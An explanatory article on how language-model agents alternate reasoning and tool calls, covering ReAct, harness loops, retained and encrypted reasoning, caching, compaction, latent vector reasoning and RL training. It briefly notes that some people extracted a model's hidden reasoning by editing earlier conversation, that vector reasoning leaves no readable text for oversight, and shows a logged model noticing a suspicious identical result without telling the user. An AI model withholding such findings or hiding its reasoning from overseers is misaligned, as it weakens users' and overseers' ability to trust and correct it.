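# How language-model agents alternate reasoning and action, and how people intervene during their tasks

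## What does it mean for a language model to alternate reasoning and action?

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps instead of answering in one reply. For example, an agent asked to change a computer program reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next. The model often writes reasoning to itself between these actions. Writing new reasoning between actions, after seeing their results, is called interleaved reasoning. Because the work takes time and leaves a written record, a person can follow it, stop it or correct it before the agent finishes.

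The central component of an agent is a language model, as in a chatbot. A language model reads text and writes a continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its context is all the text it can read when it writes the next token, including the instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier output. The model can only write text, so it cannot open a file or visit a web page.

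The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the model's actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model. The model then writes either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is structured text that specifies an action for the harness, such as running a command that prints a file. The harness runs the command, adds the output, called the observation, to the end of the context, and sends the longer context back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message instead of a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

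In Bolin's running example a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The model's first response has two parts: a short passage of reasoning about the request, and a tool call to print the README as it stands. Text that a model writes to itself before an action or an answer is a reasoning trace, and one such passage is a thought. The full record of an attempt, with its reasoning, actions and observations in order, is a trajectory. This one ends when the model reports that it has added the diagram. (The user replies that the bike shed is missing, and a new turn begins.)

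### Reasoning without action, and action without reasoning

Before 2022 was out, researchers had mostly studied the two halves of this loop apart.

The reasoning half goes back to January 2022, when *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models solve more problems if they write out the intermediate steps before the answer. The method needs no training. The prompt starts with a few solved problems, which the model imitates. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first includes the steps that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 and 6 make 11. The model then has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the ordinary example, but worked its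 way to the correct answer, 9, after the chain-of-thought example.

Why should writing the steps down help? Wei and colleagues ran two checks that bear on this. They had the model write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and they had it write the reasoning after the answer. Neither variant did much better than no reasoning at all. So the extra output is worth little by itself, and the steps have to be in the context before the model commits to an answer. (The gains also appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller ones wrote fluent chains that made no sense.)

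Unlike the apple problem, most questions about the world don't state every fact the model needs, so a chain of thought has to draw on what the model learned in training. If the model writes down a false fact, the next step builds on it. One of the demonstrations that Wei and colleagues wrote ends with commands for a robot. A person asks for something that isn't a fruit, the reasoning leads to an energy bar, and the commands run from finding the bar to handing it over. All of the reasoning comes before the robot moves, so the plan doesn't include what to do if there is no energy bar in the kitchen.

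Work on action, by contrast, left out written reasoning. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-based web browser, using about 6,000 demonstrations by people and about 21,500 human judgments of which of two answers was better. At each step, the model reads a summary of the current state, including the question and the text of the open page. It must reply with one command from a short list: search, follow a link, find a phrase, quote a passage, scroll, go back or stop. Any other text counts as an invalid action, which uses up one of the allowed steps and has no other effect. Each step starts from a fresh context with only the summary as memory, so a note the model wrote to itself would be lost by the next step.

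Language models also alternate reasoning and action in robotics. In SayCan, a planner for household robots, a language model rates how well each skill on a fixed list would serve the instruction, and a separately trained function estimates whether the robot can carry out that skill from its current state. The system multiplies the two numbers to rank the skills. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) points out that this approach assumes every step succeeds. If the gripper drops a can, the language model receives no text reporting the failure.

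Their own system closes that gap by writing into the prompt whether the last skill worked, which objects are in view, and sometimes a person's answer to a question the model asked. In a simulated task of sorting blocks into bowls of the same color, the robot succeeded 56% of the time when the model received only a list of objects. It succeeded 82% of the time when the model also received a running description of progress, but this version also used some chain-of-thought reasoning, so the description may not account for all of the improvement.

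Huang and colleagues gave the model better information about its environment but little room to reason about it. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) argued that the resulting text is not an inner monologue, because it is limited to the state of the environment and what remains to be done. That is a fair description of the general design, but it slightly understates the chain-of-thought version, in which the model does infer which sub-goals it has reached.

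### ReAct: thoughts as a kind of action

Yao and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, published ReAct (from "reason" and "act") in October 2022. They begin with a standard description of an agent in an environment. At time step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ from a set A of available actions. Its choice depends on the context, which is everything it has seen and done so far:

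cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

An agent chooses each action using a policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of taking action aₜ given the context cₜ. In a language-model agent, the model serves as the policy.

The trouble is that the path from cₜ to aₜ may hide a good deal of work. After three searches, an agent may have to combine what it found, notice what is still missing and phrase a fourth search, all in the single jump from context to command. Yao and colleagues' remedy is to enlarge the set of actions from A to

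Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language, meaning any text at all. If the agent picks an action from A, the harness executes it and the environment responds, so the new context is the old one plus the action and a fresh observation: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). If the agent picks something from L, that is a thought, which we can write âₜ. Nothing executes it and no observation comes back. The new context is simply cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

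A thought changes the context but not the world. In WebShop, a simulated online store that Yao and colleagues used as a test, the model can write that a certain nightstand looks like a good buy, but only the buy command orders it. The same model writes both the thought and the command as text, and their effects differ because the harness handles them differently. Yao and Cao (2022), in a blog post also titled *ReAct*, describe reasoning traces as affecting "the internal state of the model", which could mislead a newcomer because the model's parameters stay fixed throughout the task. A thought changes the text the model reads before its next choice.

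A thought, then, adds no outside information. When it helps, it does so in the same way as a chain of thought, by splitting one hard step into several easier ones, each written down where the next can use it. Yao and colleagues call this reasoning to act. The opposite direction, acting to reason, supplies facts that the model would have to recall or invent if it used a chain of thought alone.

Poor thoughts also stay in the context, and Yao and colleagues saw a recurrent failure in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions without getting out of the loop. A person can edit a thought to change what the model reads when it picks its next action. The formalism guarantees only that the thought is available to the model, so experiments have to measure how much the next action depends on it.

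Since L has no limit, an agent would struggle to learn from scratch which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used a model that already had a strong command of language, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and did not change its parameters. They showed it between one and six worked examples, depending on the task. These were easy to write because a person just solved the task and typed their thoughts alongside their actions.

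The examples also set how often the model reasons. For answering questions and checking facts, Yao and colleagues used dense thoughts, one before every action. For tasks with long strings of actions, they used sparse thoughts, which appear only where they seem useful. One such task was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where examining a sheet of paper under a desk lamp can mean searching dozens of places and may take an expert more than 50 steps. Thoughts before every step would be mostly unnecessary there. With sparse thoughts, the model has to decide at each point whether to think or act instead of following a fixed pattern, so the timing of reasoning becomes part of the policy.

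Thoughts do several jobs in these trajectories:

- They split a goal into parts, as when the agent decides to find the lamp and the paper separately.
- They extract the relevant fact from a long observation, or record that the fact is not there.
- They track progress, noting that one sub-goal is complete and which comes next.
- They handle exceptions, such as a search that returns the wrong page.
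- They bring in common sense or simple arithmetic: lamps tend to stand on desks, shelves and dressers, and a magazine founded in 1844 is older than one founded in 1989.

### One question, three ways

The complete trajectory below comes from the prompt that Yao and colleagues wrote for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. A person wrote it as an example for the model to imitate, so it shows the intended pattern but is not evidence of how well a model follows it.

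The agent has three actions. *Search* takes the name of a Wikipedia page and returns the page's first five sentences or, if no such page exists, five similar names. *Lookup* returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, much like the find function in a browser. *Finish* submits an answer and ends the task. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose search tools weaker than others available at the time, to imitate how a person would use Wikipedia and to force the model to find the right page by reasoning.

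To answer the question, the agent must find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. An orogeny is an episode of mountain building. Here is a condensed version of the trajectory.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area its eastern sector reaches, then that area's elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | An episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
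| 2 | No word of an eastern sector, so look for that phrase | lookup[eastern sector] | The eastern sector reaches into the High Plains |
| 3 | The area is the High Plains, so find its elevation | search[High Plains] | The name can mean either of two regions |
| 4 | Try the High Plains of the United States | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| 5 | That range answers the question | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | None; the task is over |

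The opening thought splits the question into three smaller ones and puts them in order. The model has not yet acted, but the plan is now in its context, where it can use it at every later step. The search that follows finds the right page but returns the wrong sentences from it. The second thought records what is missing, which makes the lookup a sensible next step because the phrase may well appear further down the page.

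In its third thought, the agent takes the name "High Plains" from the observation and uses it in the plan in place of "the area", which leaves a simple problem. But the name is ambiguous, and the search returns a page that only lists the possibilities. In the fourth thought, the agent chooses the American region. The mention of Colorado probably explains this choice, but the written thought contains only the decision. In the last thought, the agent picks two numbers out of a paragraph of geography and matches them to the question.

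Yao and colleagues made the comparison prompts by removing parts of this material. Removing the actions and observations leaves a chain of thought: the eastern sector extends into the High Plains, the High Plains rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, so the answer is 1,800 to 7,000 feet. This version is shorter and reads just as well. Both facts are correct because the person who wrote the example had them at hand. A model that answers a new question in the same style has to produce such facts from memory, and a false one would read the same as a true one. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of wrong answers by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning were the most common cause of failure when the model used reasoning alone.

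If we remove the thoughts instead, only the actions (search, lookup, search, search, finish) and the observations between them remain. The context still contains all the evidence, unlike that of WebGPT's browsing model. But the model must now get from the ambiguous page to the American one, and from a paragraph to a pair of numbers, without writing out any intermediate reasoning. In the household game, Yao and colleagues show an agent without thoughts failing to recognize that the pepper shaker it wants is not in the sink, and issuing one impossible command after another. ReAct scored higher than acting alone on all four of their benchmarks, but its results against reasoning alone were mixed.

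In all these experiments the pattern came from examples in the prompt. The biggest change since then is that models now learn it in training. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces this shift. Long prompts were slow and expensive, and long trajectories broke easily, so from 2023 researchers increasingly trained models on recorded examples of tool use. Imitating these examples taught models little about exploring or recovering from mistakes, so since about 2024 the emphasis has moved to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns reward. Yao and colleagues had already tried imitation in 2022, training smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful trajectories from prompted models. Today a Codex user types a request without supplying sample thoughts. The model returns its reasoning and its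 tool call as two separately labeled items, and the harness runs the call.

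## What happens at each step when a model reasons between tool calls?

The harness drives the loop with a short piece of ordinary code. Without the details, it looks like this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request

repeat until the run hits a limit or a person stops it:
    output  = model(context)      # reasoning, then a tool call or an answer
    context = context + output
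    if output contains no tool call:
        return the answer
    for each call in output:
        if the rules allow the call:
            observation = run(call)
        else:
            observation = "call refused"
        context = context + observation
```

The model does only the work of one line, `output = model(context)`. The harness does the rest.

Before the first step, the harness adds a description of each tool to the context, including its name, purpose and arguments. Lambert, in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, stresses that the model never connects to anything. Training teaches it to write requests that match the descriptions and to expect the results in its context.

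The model then writes its reasoning, followed by the tool call, usually in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The model stops generating after the call. The harness parses the call and checks whether its rules allow the action. It can also ask a person for approval at this point. If the action is allowed, the harness runs the call and appends the observation. One output can contain several calls, so each observation includes an identifier that matches it to its call.

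The model then resumes generating in response to a new request. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for its programming agent Claude Code, the model retains nothing between requests, so the harness sends the full context again every time. The model can't use anything the harness leaves out of the next request.

A limit on steps, time or tokens can end the loop before the model gives its answer, and so can a person.

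Some steps contain no reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models decide at each request whether reasoning would improve the answer, and may skip it if the request is simple. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* adds that some Claude models also skip it when a developer's settings force a tool call (the newest models reject the combination of reasoning and a forced tool call). So an action without reasoning before it isn't a sign that something went wrong.

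A model can also make several calls in a row without reasoning between them. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Without interleaved reasoning, Claude reasons once at the start, gets $7,500 from a calculator and the $5,200 average from a database, and answers that the revenue is 44% above average. With interleaved reasoning, it also reasons after each result, but it makes the same calls and gives the same answer because its first plan works. If the database had returned an error, reasoning between calls would have let the model work out a new plan before its next call.

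### A complete log

*Thinking Mode*, a developer guide from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, includes the log of a small agent that looks up the weather. DeepSeek returns the model's reasoning as readable text, so the log shows every block of it. A condensed version follows.

| Block | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developer | Descriptions of two tools: get_date, and get_weather, which needs a city and a date |
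| 2 | User | Asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou |
| 3 | Model (reasoning) | First get tomorrow's date, then call the weather function |
| 4 | Model (visible note) | Tells the user that the date comes first |
| 5 | Model (tool call) | get_date() |
| 6 | Harness (observation) | 2026-04-19 |
| 7 | Model (reasoning) | Tomorrow is April 20, so call the weather function for Hangzhou |
| 8 | Model (tool call) | get_weather(Hangzhou, 2026-04-20) |
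| 9 | Harness (observation) | Cloudy, 7 to 13°C |
| 10 | Model (reasoning) | The result is in, so pass it on |
| 11 | Model (answer) | The forecast, with advice to bring a light jacket |
| 12 | User | Asks about tomorrow's weather in Guangzhou |
| 13 | Model (reasoning) | Tomorrow is April 20, so the weather function can come straight away |
| 14 | Model (tool call) | get_weather(Guangzhou, 2026-04-20) |
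| 15 | Harness (observation) | Cloudy, 7 to 13°C |
| 16 | Model (reasoning) | The result is the same as for Hangzhou |
| 17 | Model (answer) | The forecast, again with a light jacket |

For the second question, the model doesn't look up the date again. It could have taken the date from the old observation, its earlier reasoning or the earlier weather call, so we can't tell from the log whether the retained reasoning helped.

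The two forecasts match because DeepSeek's sample code uses a stand-in for the weather service that returns the same line for every city. The model remarks on the match in block 16 but doesn't mention it in its answer to the user. Someone who read only the answers would have less reason to suspect a fault.

### Which reasoning stays in the context?

When the harness builds the next request, it can include the earlier thoughts or leave them out. Suppose that at step t the model writes a thought âₜ and a call aₜ, and the harness returns an observation oₜ₊₁. With retained reasoning, the next context is

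cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

and without it

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, distinguish ordinary chat, which omits earlier reasoning, from a tool loop, which keeps it. Either way, the model writes a thought and the call that directly follows it in one output, so the thought is available for that call, and dropping the thought affects only later steps.

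A harness that keeps only what the user can see, plus the calls and their results, would remove blocks 3, 7 and 10 from the weather log before the second question but keep the note in block 4. A harness that keeps only commands and observations would also remove that note, leaving the model with a list of what it did but not why.

Without its earlier reasoning, a model could often guess why it made each tool call. The purpose of a date lookup followed by a weather lookup, for example, is obvious. The model would have less evidence of the approaches it considered and rejected, because it ran no commands for them. That seems to me the best argument for keeping the reasoning.

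Dropping the reasoning saves space and money, and it removes mistaken thoughts that could mislead later steps. But OpenAI measured an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, when developers sent the reasoning back to the model.

Most systems keep a model's reasoning throughout a turn, which runs from a user's message to the model's final reply and can include many tool calls. They differ in what happens to that reasoning when the user writes again. In 2025 the usual practice was to drop it. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained its models to do without reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) gives a similar rule for its open-weight gpt-oss models, under which reasoning is kept while tool calls continue and dropped after the final message,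 though the calls themselves may stay. Claude's interface also ignored reasoning from previous turns, according to AWS's *Extended thinking* guide.

Alibaba's Qwen3 puts its rule for which reasoning to keep in the chat template, the script that turns a list of messages into the single text the model reads. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how the template searches backward for the latest message from the user rather than a tool, and uses it as a checkpoint for applying the rule.

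Newer systems keep more of the reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI made this the default with GPT-5.6, although the reasoning carries over only within one family of models. DeepSeek V4 requires all later requests to include the reasoning from any turn with tool calls, and ignores reasoning from turns without them. The model card in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF* lists, as a new feature of Qwen3.6, an option to retain old reasoning. One of OpenAI's code samples suggests why this is useful. The user asks the model to find the likely bug in a program, then asks it in a second message to fix the bug. If the harness drops the reasoning between the two messages, the model still has its own report, but not the explanations it considered and ruled out.

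A developer's program can retain a model's reasoning without being able to read it. OpenAI's interface returns the reasoning as an opaque item, which the program stores and sends back, though a summary is available. Anthropic encrypts the reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models, according to its *Preserved thinking* help page, which adds that some had obtained it by editing the earlier conversation until Claude printed it. On its newest models, Anthropic's interface therefore checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a block of reasoning are unchanged. If they have changed, it returns an error or, if the developer chooses, removes the block.

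A person can correct a ReAct agent by editing one of its thoughts, but if the agent's reasoning is encrypted, they have to add a new message instead.

### How applications lose reasoning by mistake

After releasing its M2 model, the Chinese company MiniMax found that many applications failed to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), MiniMax mainly blames OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, which is widely used but had no support for returning reasoning. Anthropic's format supported this, but many applications still omitted the reasoning. Software that translates between formats can cause the same problem. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* page warns that Claude's reasoning with tools is not fully compatible with programs built for OpenAI's format.

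A developer can easily leave the model's reasoning out of the message history by mistake. In the sample code of *Interleaved Thinking*, a guide to the open-source program vLLM, which runs models, a single line copies the reasoning into the history. Without that line, the agent would still call tools and give answers, but with less information.

DeepSeek's interface instead rejects a request that lacks the required reasoning. Users of the code editor Cursor ran into this error and asked for a fix in the forum thread *Compatibility with DeepSeek model's design to return reasoning content after tool calls?* The error alerts developers to the missing reasoning, but other losses are harder to notice. For example, if a developer switches to another model family in the middle of a task, OpenAI's interface omits the incompatible reasoning and continues.

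### What a long run costs

Suppose an agent makes 20 calls, and each step adds 300 tokens of reasoning, 100 tokens for the call and 1,500 tokens of tool results. The run adds 38,000 tokens to the context, on top of the instructions and the request. Without the reasoning, it would add 32,000. Tool results account for 30,000 tokens, so shortening them could save more than removing all the reasoning.

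Re-reading costs more than storage. The first request contains none of these tokens, the second contains 1,900, and the twentieth contains 36,100. Over the run, the model re-reads

1,900 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 1,900 × 190 = 361,000 tokens.

In a run of n calls that adds s tokens per step, the model re-reads s × n(n − 1)/2 tokens. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the re-reading, and 40 calls would bring it to about 1.5 million tokens. The count is the same if the company stores the conversation on its own servers, since OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

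Caching removes most of this cost. As a model reads, it computes intermediate results for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. The provider can save these results and reuse them if the next request starts with exactly the same text. If anything in that text changes, the provider must recompute everything after the change. Anthropic's *prompt caching* page for developers lists the price of cached tokens as a tenth of the normal input price. In the example, all but the latest 1,900 tokens of each request are already in the cache. The 361,000 tokens then cost as much as about 69,000 at full price, before any charge for writing to the cache.

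Caching also weakens the financial case for deleting reasoning. If the user sends another message after the 20 calls and the harness has kept everything, the model reads 38,000 cached tokens for the price of 3,800 uncached ones. If the harness deletes the thoughts, the text no longer matches the cache from the first thought onward, and the model reads 32,000 tokens at full price. Each later request saves only the price of 600 uncached tokens, so it takes about 47 more requests to recover the extra cost.

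### When the context gets too long

A model's context has a maximum length. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's technical report, gives a limit of 192,000 tokens, which our example agent would reach after about 100 calls. Before then, the harness has to cut long tool results or replace part of the history with a summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic's version summarizes the older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word. If a 2,000-token summary replaced the first 15 of our 20 steps, the context would shrink from 38,000 tokens to 11,500.

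MiniMax's report treats changes to the message history as part of the agent's environment. The next state is a function of the current state, the model's output and the observation, and this function may add a message or rewrite the whole history. The model does not have to distinguish the two cases, which simplifies training, but an agent can then continue from an incomplete summary as if it were the full record.

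How much this matters depends on what the summary leaves out. If a summary of the weather log omitted the date, the agent could call get_date again. But if a user had asked a programming agent early on not to touch a certain folder, and the summary omitted that request, the agent couldn't find it in any file on the computer and would have no particular reason to ask. A harness can reduce the risk by keeping the user's messages word for word, or by blocking access to the folder in its permission rules, which work whatever the context contains.

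### Reasoning that never becomes text

*TAC-CoT* (Do, Bae and colleagues, November 2026) avoids most of the computation that written reasoning requires by having the model reason with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of text. Normally, each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces a vector that the model uses to choose one token, which it then reads as input to the next pass. During reasoning, TAC-CoT skips the choice of a token. It sends the vector through a small extra layer and feeds the result directly back into the network.

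After three such vectors, the model compares its scores for making a tool call and for giving an answer. If the tool call scores higher, the model writes the call as ordinary text, reads the observation as text, and reasons for another three vectors. A question that needs four rounds of reasoning therefore uses 12 vectors.

Do and colleagues train this behavior using trajectories with written reasoning. A decoder has to reconstruct the written thoughts from the vectors, which pushes the model to store their content there. The researchers discard the decoder after training.

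They compared the result with agents that had learned from the same trajectories but wrote out their reasoning. On HotpotQA, the largest model they tested gave exactly the right answer 45.9% of the time, against 43.4% with written reasoning, and needed about 43 forward passes per question instead of 272. Across all the tests, accuracy rose by up to 8.8 percentage points and the number of passes fell by a factor of up to 6.8. Running time fell by less, a factor of 2.3 on math and 2.4 on question answering.

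Do and colleagues think that long written reasoning gives errors more chances to build up. When they replaced the written segments with vectors one by one, in math problems without tools, average accuracy rose from 41.1% with none replaced to 44.9% with four. But their models had 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, the tasks were short, and the written reasoning used for comparison came from models trained to imitate worked examples. We can't tell from these results how the method would compare with a large model that has learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning.

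A TAC-CoT version of the weather log would still show the questions, calls, results and answers, but the thoughts would be vectors, so nobody could read the remark that the two forecasts were the same. The company that runs a model can decrypt encrypted reasoning that users can't read, but TAC-CoT leaves no text to decrypt. A developer could keep the temporary decoder and print its reconstructions, but would need separate evidence that they reflect how the vectors affect the next action.

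## How are models trained to reason and act in turn?

Developers now usually train a model in two stages to alternate reasoning and action. They first fine-tune it to imitate recorded trajectories, then use reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

Examples in the prompt were enough to get the largest version of PaLM to alternate reasoning and action. But a complex task can need more examples than fit in the context, and smaller models learn little from examples in the prompt. When Yao and colleagues tried their HotpotQA prompts on versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct did worse than prompts that asked for only an answer, only reasoning or only actions.

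### Imitating recorded trajectories

After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller models on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct became the best of the four methods. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model with any of the prompting methods, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model likewise outperformed the prompted 540-billion one. Training on direct answers or on reasoning alone worked much less well. Yao and colleagues argue that such training mostly teaches a model to memorize facts, some of them false, while training on trajectories with searches teaches it to look facts up.

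During fine-tuning, the model has to predict each token of a recorded trajectory from the tokens before it. For a trajectory of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the parameters to reduce

loss = − Σₖ mₖ log π(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

where mₖ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for tokens that don't. Yao and colleagues counted everything, including the text that came from Wikipedia. But the harness supplies the observations, so an agent never needs to write them, and a model that practices predicting them may learn to make up tool results. Developers now usually set mₖ to 0 for observations, which they call observation masking. The model still reads the observations and learns what to write after them.

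The quality of the recordings matters a great deal. Some developers produce trajectories by taking a long chain of thought and replacing some of its steps with tool calls and results. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a set of these stitched trajectories with fine-tuning it on recordings of complete runs. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school math students, the model solved 16.3% of the problems with tools but no fine-tuning, 3.7% after fine-tuning on stitched trajectories, and 29.8% after fine-tuning on complete runs. The two sets came from different projects, so stitching may not explain the whole gap. Still, a complete run shows why the model called a tool when it did and how it responded when a call failed, which a stitched trajectory can easily miss.

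*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds failures on purpose. One model plans the next step of a math problem with access to a reference solution, and a second model writes the thought and the code. In about a tenth of the code steps, the software either corrupts the code or replaces its result with a fake error, such as a timeout. In one trajectory, the code contains "imprt" instead of "import", and the interpreter returns a syntax error. The model identifies the typo in its next thought and runs the corrected code.

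Fine-tuning can also encourage a model to follow advice that its prompt doesn't include. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes an example for tasks that involve building an application. Experts wrote detailed advice, such as to write a specification first and to test the result. The model that produced the trajectories received all of this advice, but MiniMax removed parts of it from the copies used for training.

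### Reinforcement learning on whole trajectories

Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* that a model trained only by imitation tends to inherit its teacher's mistakes and level off near its teacher's performance. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher, but it needs tasks whose results software can check. For a math problem, the software compares the final answer with the known one. For a bug fix, MiniMax runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

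Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a variant of it. One round goes as follows:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, often eight, with working tools. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The software scores each outcome, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. It computes each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group.
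4. It updates the parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The next round starts from the updated model.

If attempt i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. In its simplest form, the update then moves the parameters in the direction

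Σᵢ Σₖ mᵢₖ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢₖ | context)

where ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that most increases the probability of the token yᵢₖ. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The mask m works as it does in fine-tuning. If the weather log from DeepSeek's guide were an attempt with an advantage of +1, the update would make the model's thoughts, notes, calls and answers more likely. The date and the forecasts would remain in the context but drop out of the sum.

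Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Yu and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model attempt each problem eight times before training and discarded the problems it always or never solved. A weaker 7-billion-parameter model had stalled on their full set of problems but began to improve once they chose problems to suit its ability.

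Developers also limit how far a round can change the model. In the basic version, once a token in a successful attempt has become 20% more likely, the update stops increasing its probability. Yu and colleagues raised this limit to 28% and added a penalty for overlong outputs. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached 68.1% on AIME 2025, compared with a best score of 40.9% with the basic version. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed. With a limit of 35%, the model improved faster at first but did worse later.

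### One reward for dozens of steps

In GRPO, every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose an agent makes 19 sensible tool calls and then misreads the last result. If the other attempts in its group succeed, the update makes those 19 calls less likely, along with the mistake. In a successful attempt, a pointless search gets as much credit as the one that found the answer. Working out which steps deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem.

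Over many attempts, useful steps turn up more often in successes than in failures, so errors in crediting individual steps partly cancel out. But this takes more attempts as trajectories get longer. MiniMax's agents can take thousands of actions in a trajectory of up to 192,000 tokens, and according to its report, outcome rewards alone are insufficient at that length. MiniMax adds penalties for malformed tool calls and for mixing languages, and rewards for well-structured reasoning and for finishing quickly. Each step's advantage counts only the rewards from that step onward, so a penalty for a malformed call at step 30 doesn't count against step 31.

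DeepTool goes further and scores every step against a reference. He and colleagues cut each recorded trajectory into separate exercises. For step t, the model receives the problem and the recorded history up to step t − 1, and writes one thought and one action. The reward is

r = (1 if the format is right, otherwise 0) × similarity(action, reference action).

The similarity is twice the number of characters in matching blocks, divided by the combined length of the two actions. The thought has no score of its own. The model samples four versions of each step and GRPO compares them, so a thought gets credit if the code that follows it is closer to the reference than the code in the other versions.

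This gives the model feedback on each step, but the score measures how closely the text matches the reference, not whether the code is correct. If the reference is `print(6*7)`, the equivalent `print(7*6)` scores 0.8, while `print(6*8)`, which gives the wrong result, scores 0.9. The model also always continues from the recorded history, so it can practice recovering from mistakes in the recordings but not from its own earlier ones.

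He and colleagues report these scores, in percent, for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and the other tests cover math.

| Test | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.2 | 38.3 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.1 | 25.8 | 28.6 |
| MATH500 | 51.9 | 70.4 | 84.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.4 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
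| AMC 2023 | 21.7 | 68.1 | 64.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.0 | 20.4 | 28.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32.4 | 44.8 | 45.3 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the AMC score by about four points, although He and colleagues describe the improvement across the two stages as monotonic. It also lowered the AIME 2025 score of a second, 4-billion-parameter model from 35.0% to 30.0%. In the table, fine-tuning accounts for most of the gain on every test, including 35 of the 37 points on AIME 2024. He and colleagues didn't train the same fine-tuned model with outcome rewards alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the step rewards helped.

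### How much thinking, and how much acting?

Yu and colleagues found two patterns in the models they trained. In what they call the reactive mode, the model thinks briefly and calls tools often. In the deliberative mode, it thinks for longer and makes fewer calls. Their strongest models were deliberative, even though the reward included a small bonus for each tool call. More than 70% of these models' tool calls ran successfully, a much higher rate than for the reactive models.

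Yu and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity. But they compared models that also differed in ability and training, so the result doesn't show that a given agent would improve if it made fewer calls. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a case in which more calls went with higher accuracy. They fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model on trajectories from two teachers of similar accuracy. One teacher ran many short pieces of code, while the other wrote long programs and ran them less often. The model trained on the first teacher's trajectories made about 29 calls per problem, compared with about one for the model trained on the second's. It was also more accurate, and its responses were about half as long. Short calls suited this setup because the Python session kept its variables between calls, so each call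 could build on the last. The number of calls alone is probably a poor guide to how well an agent uses its tools.

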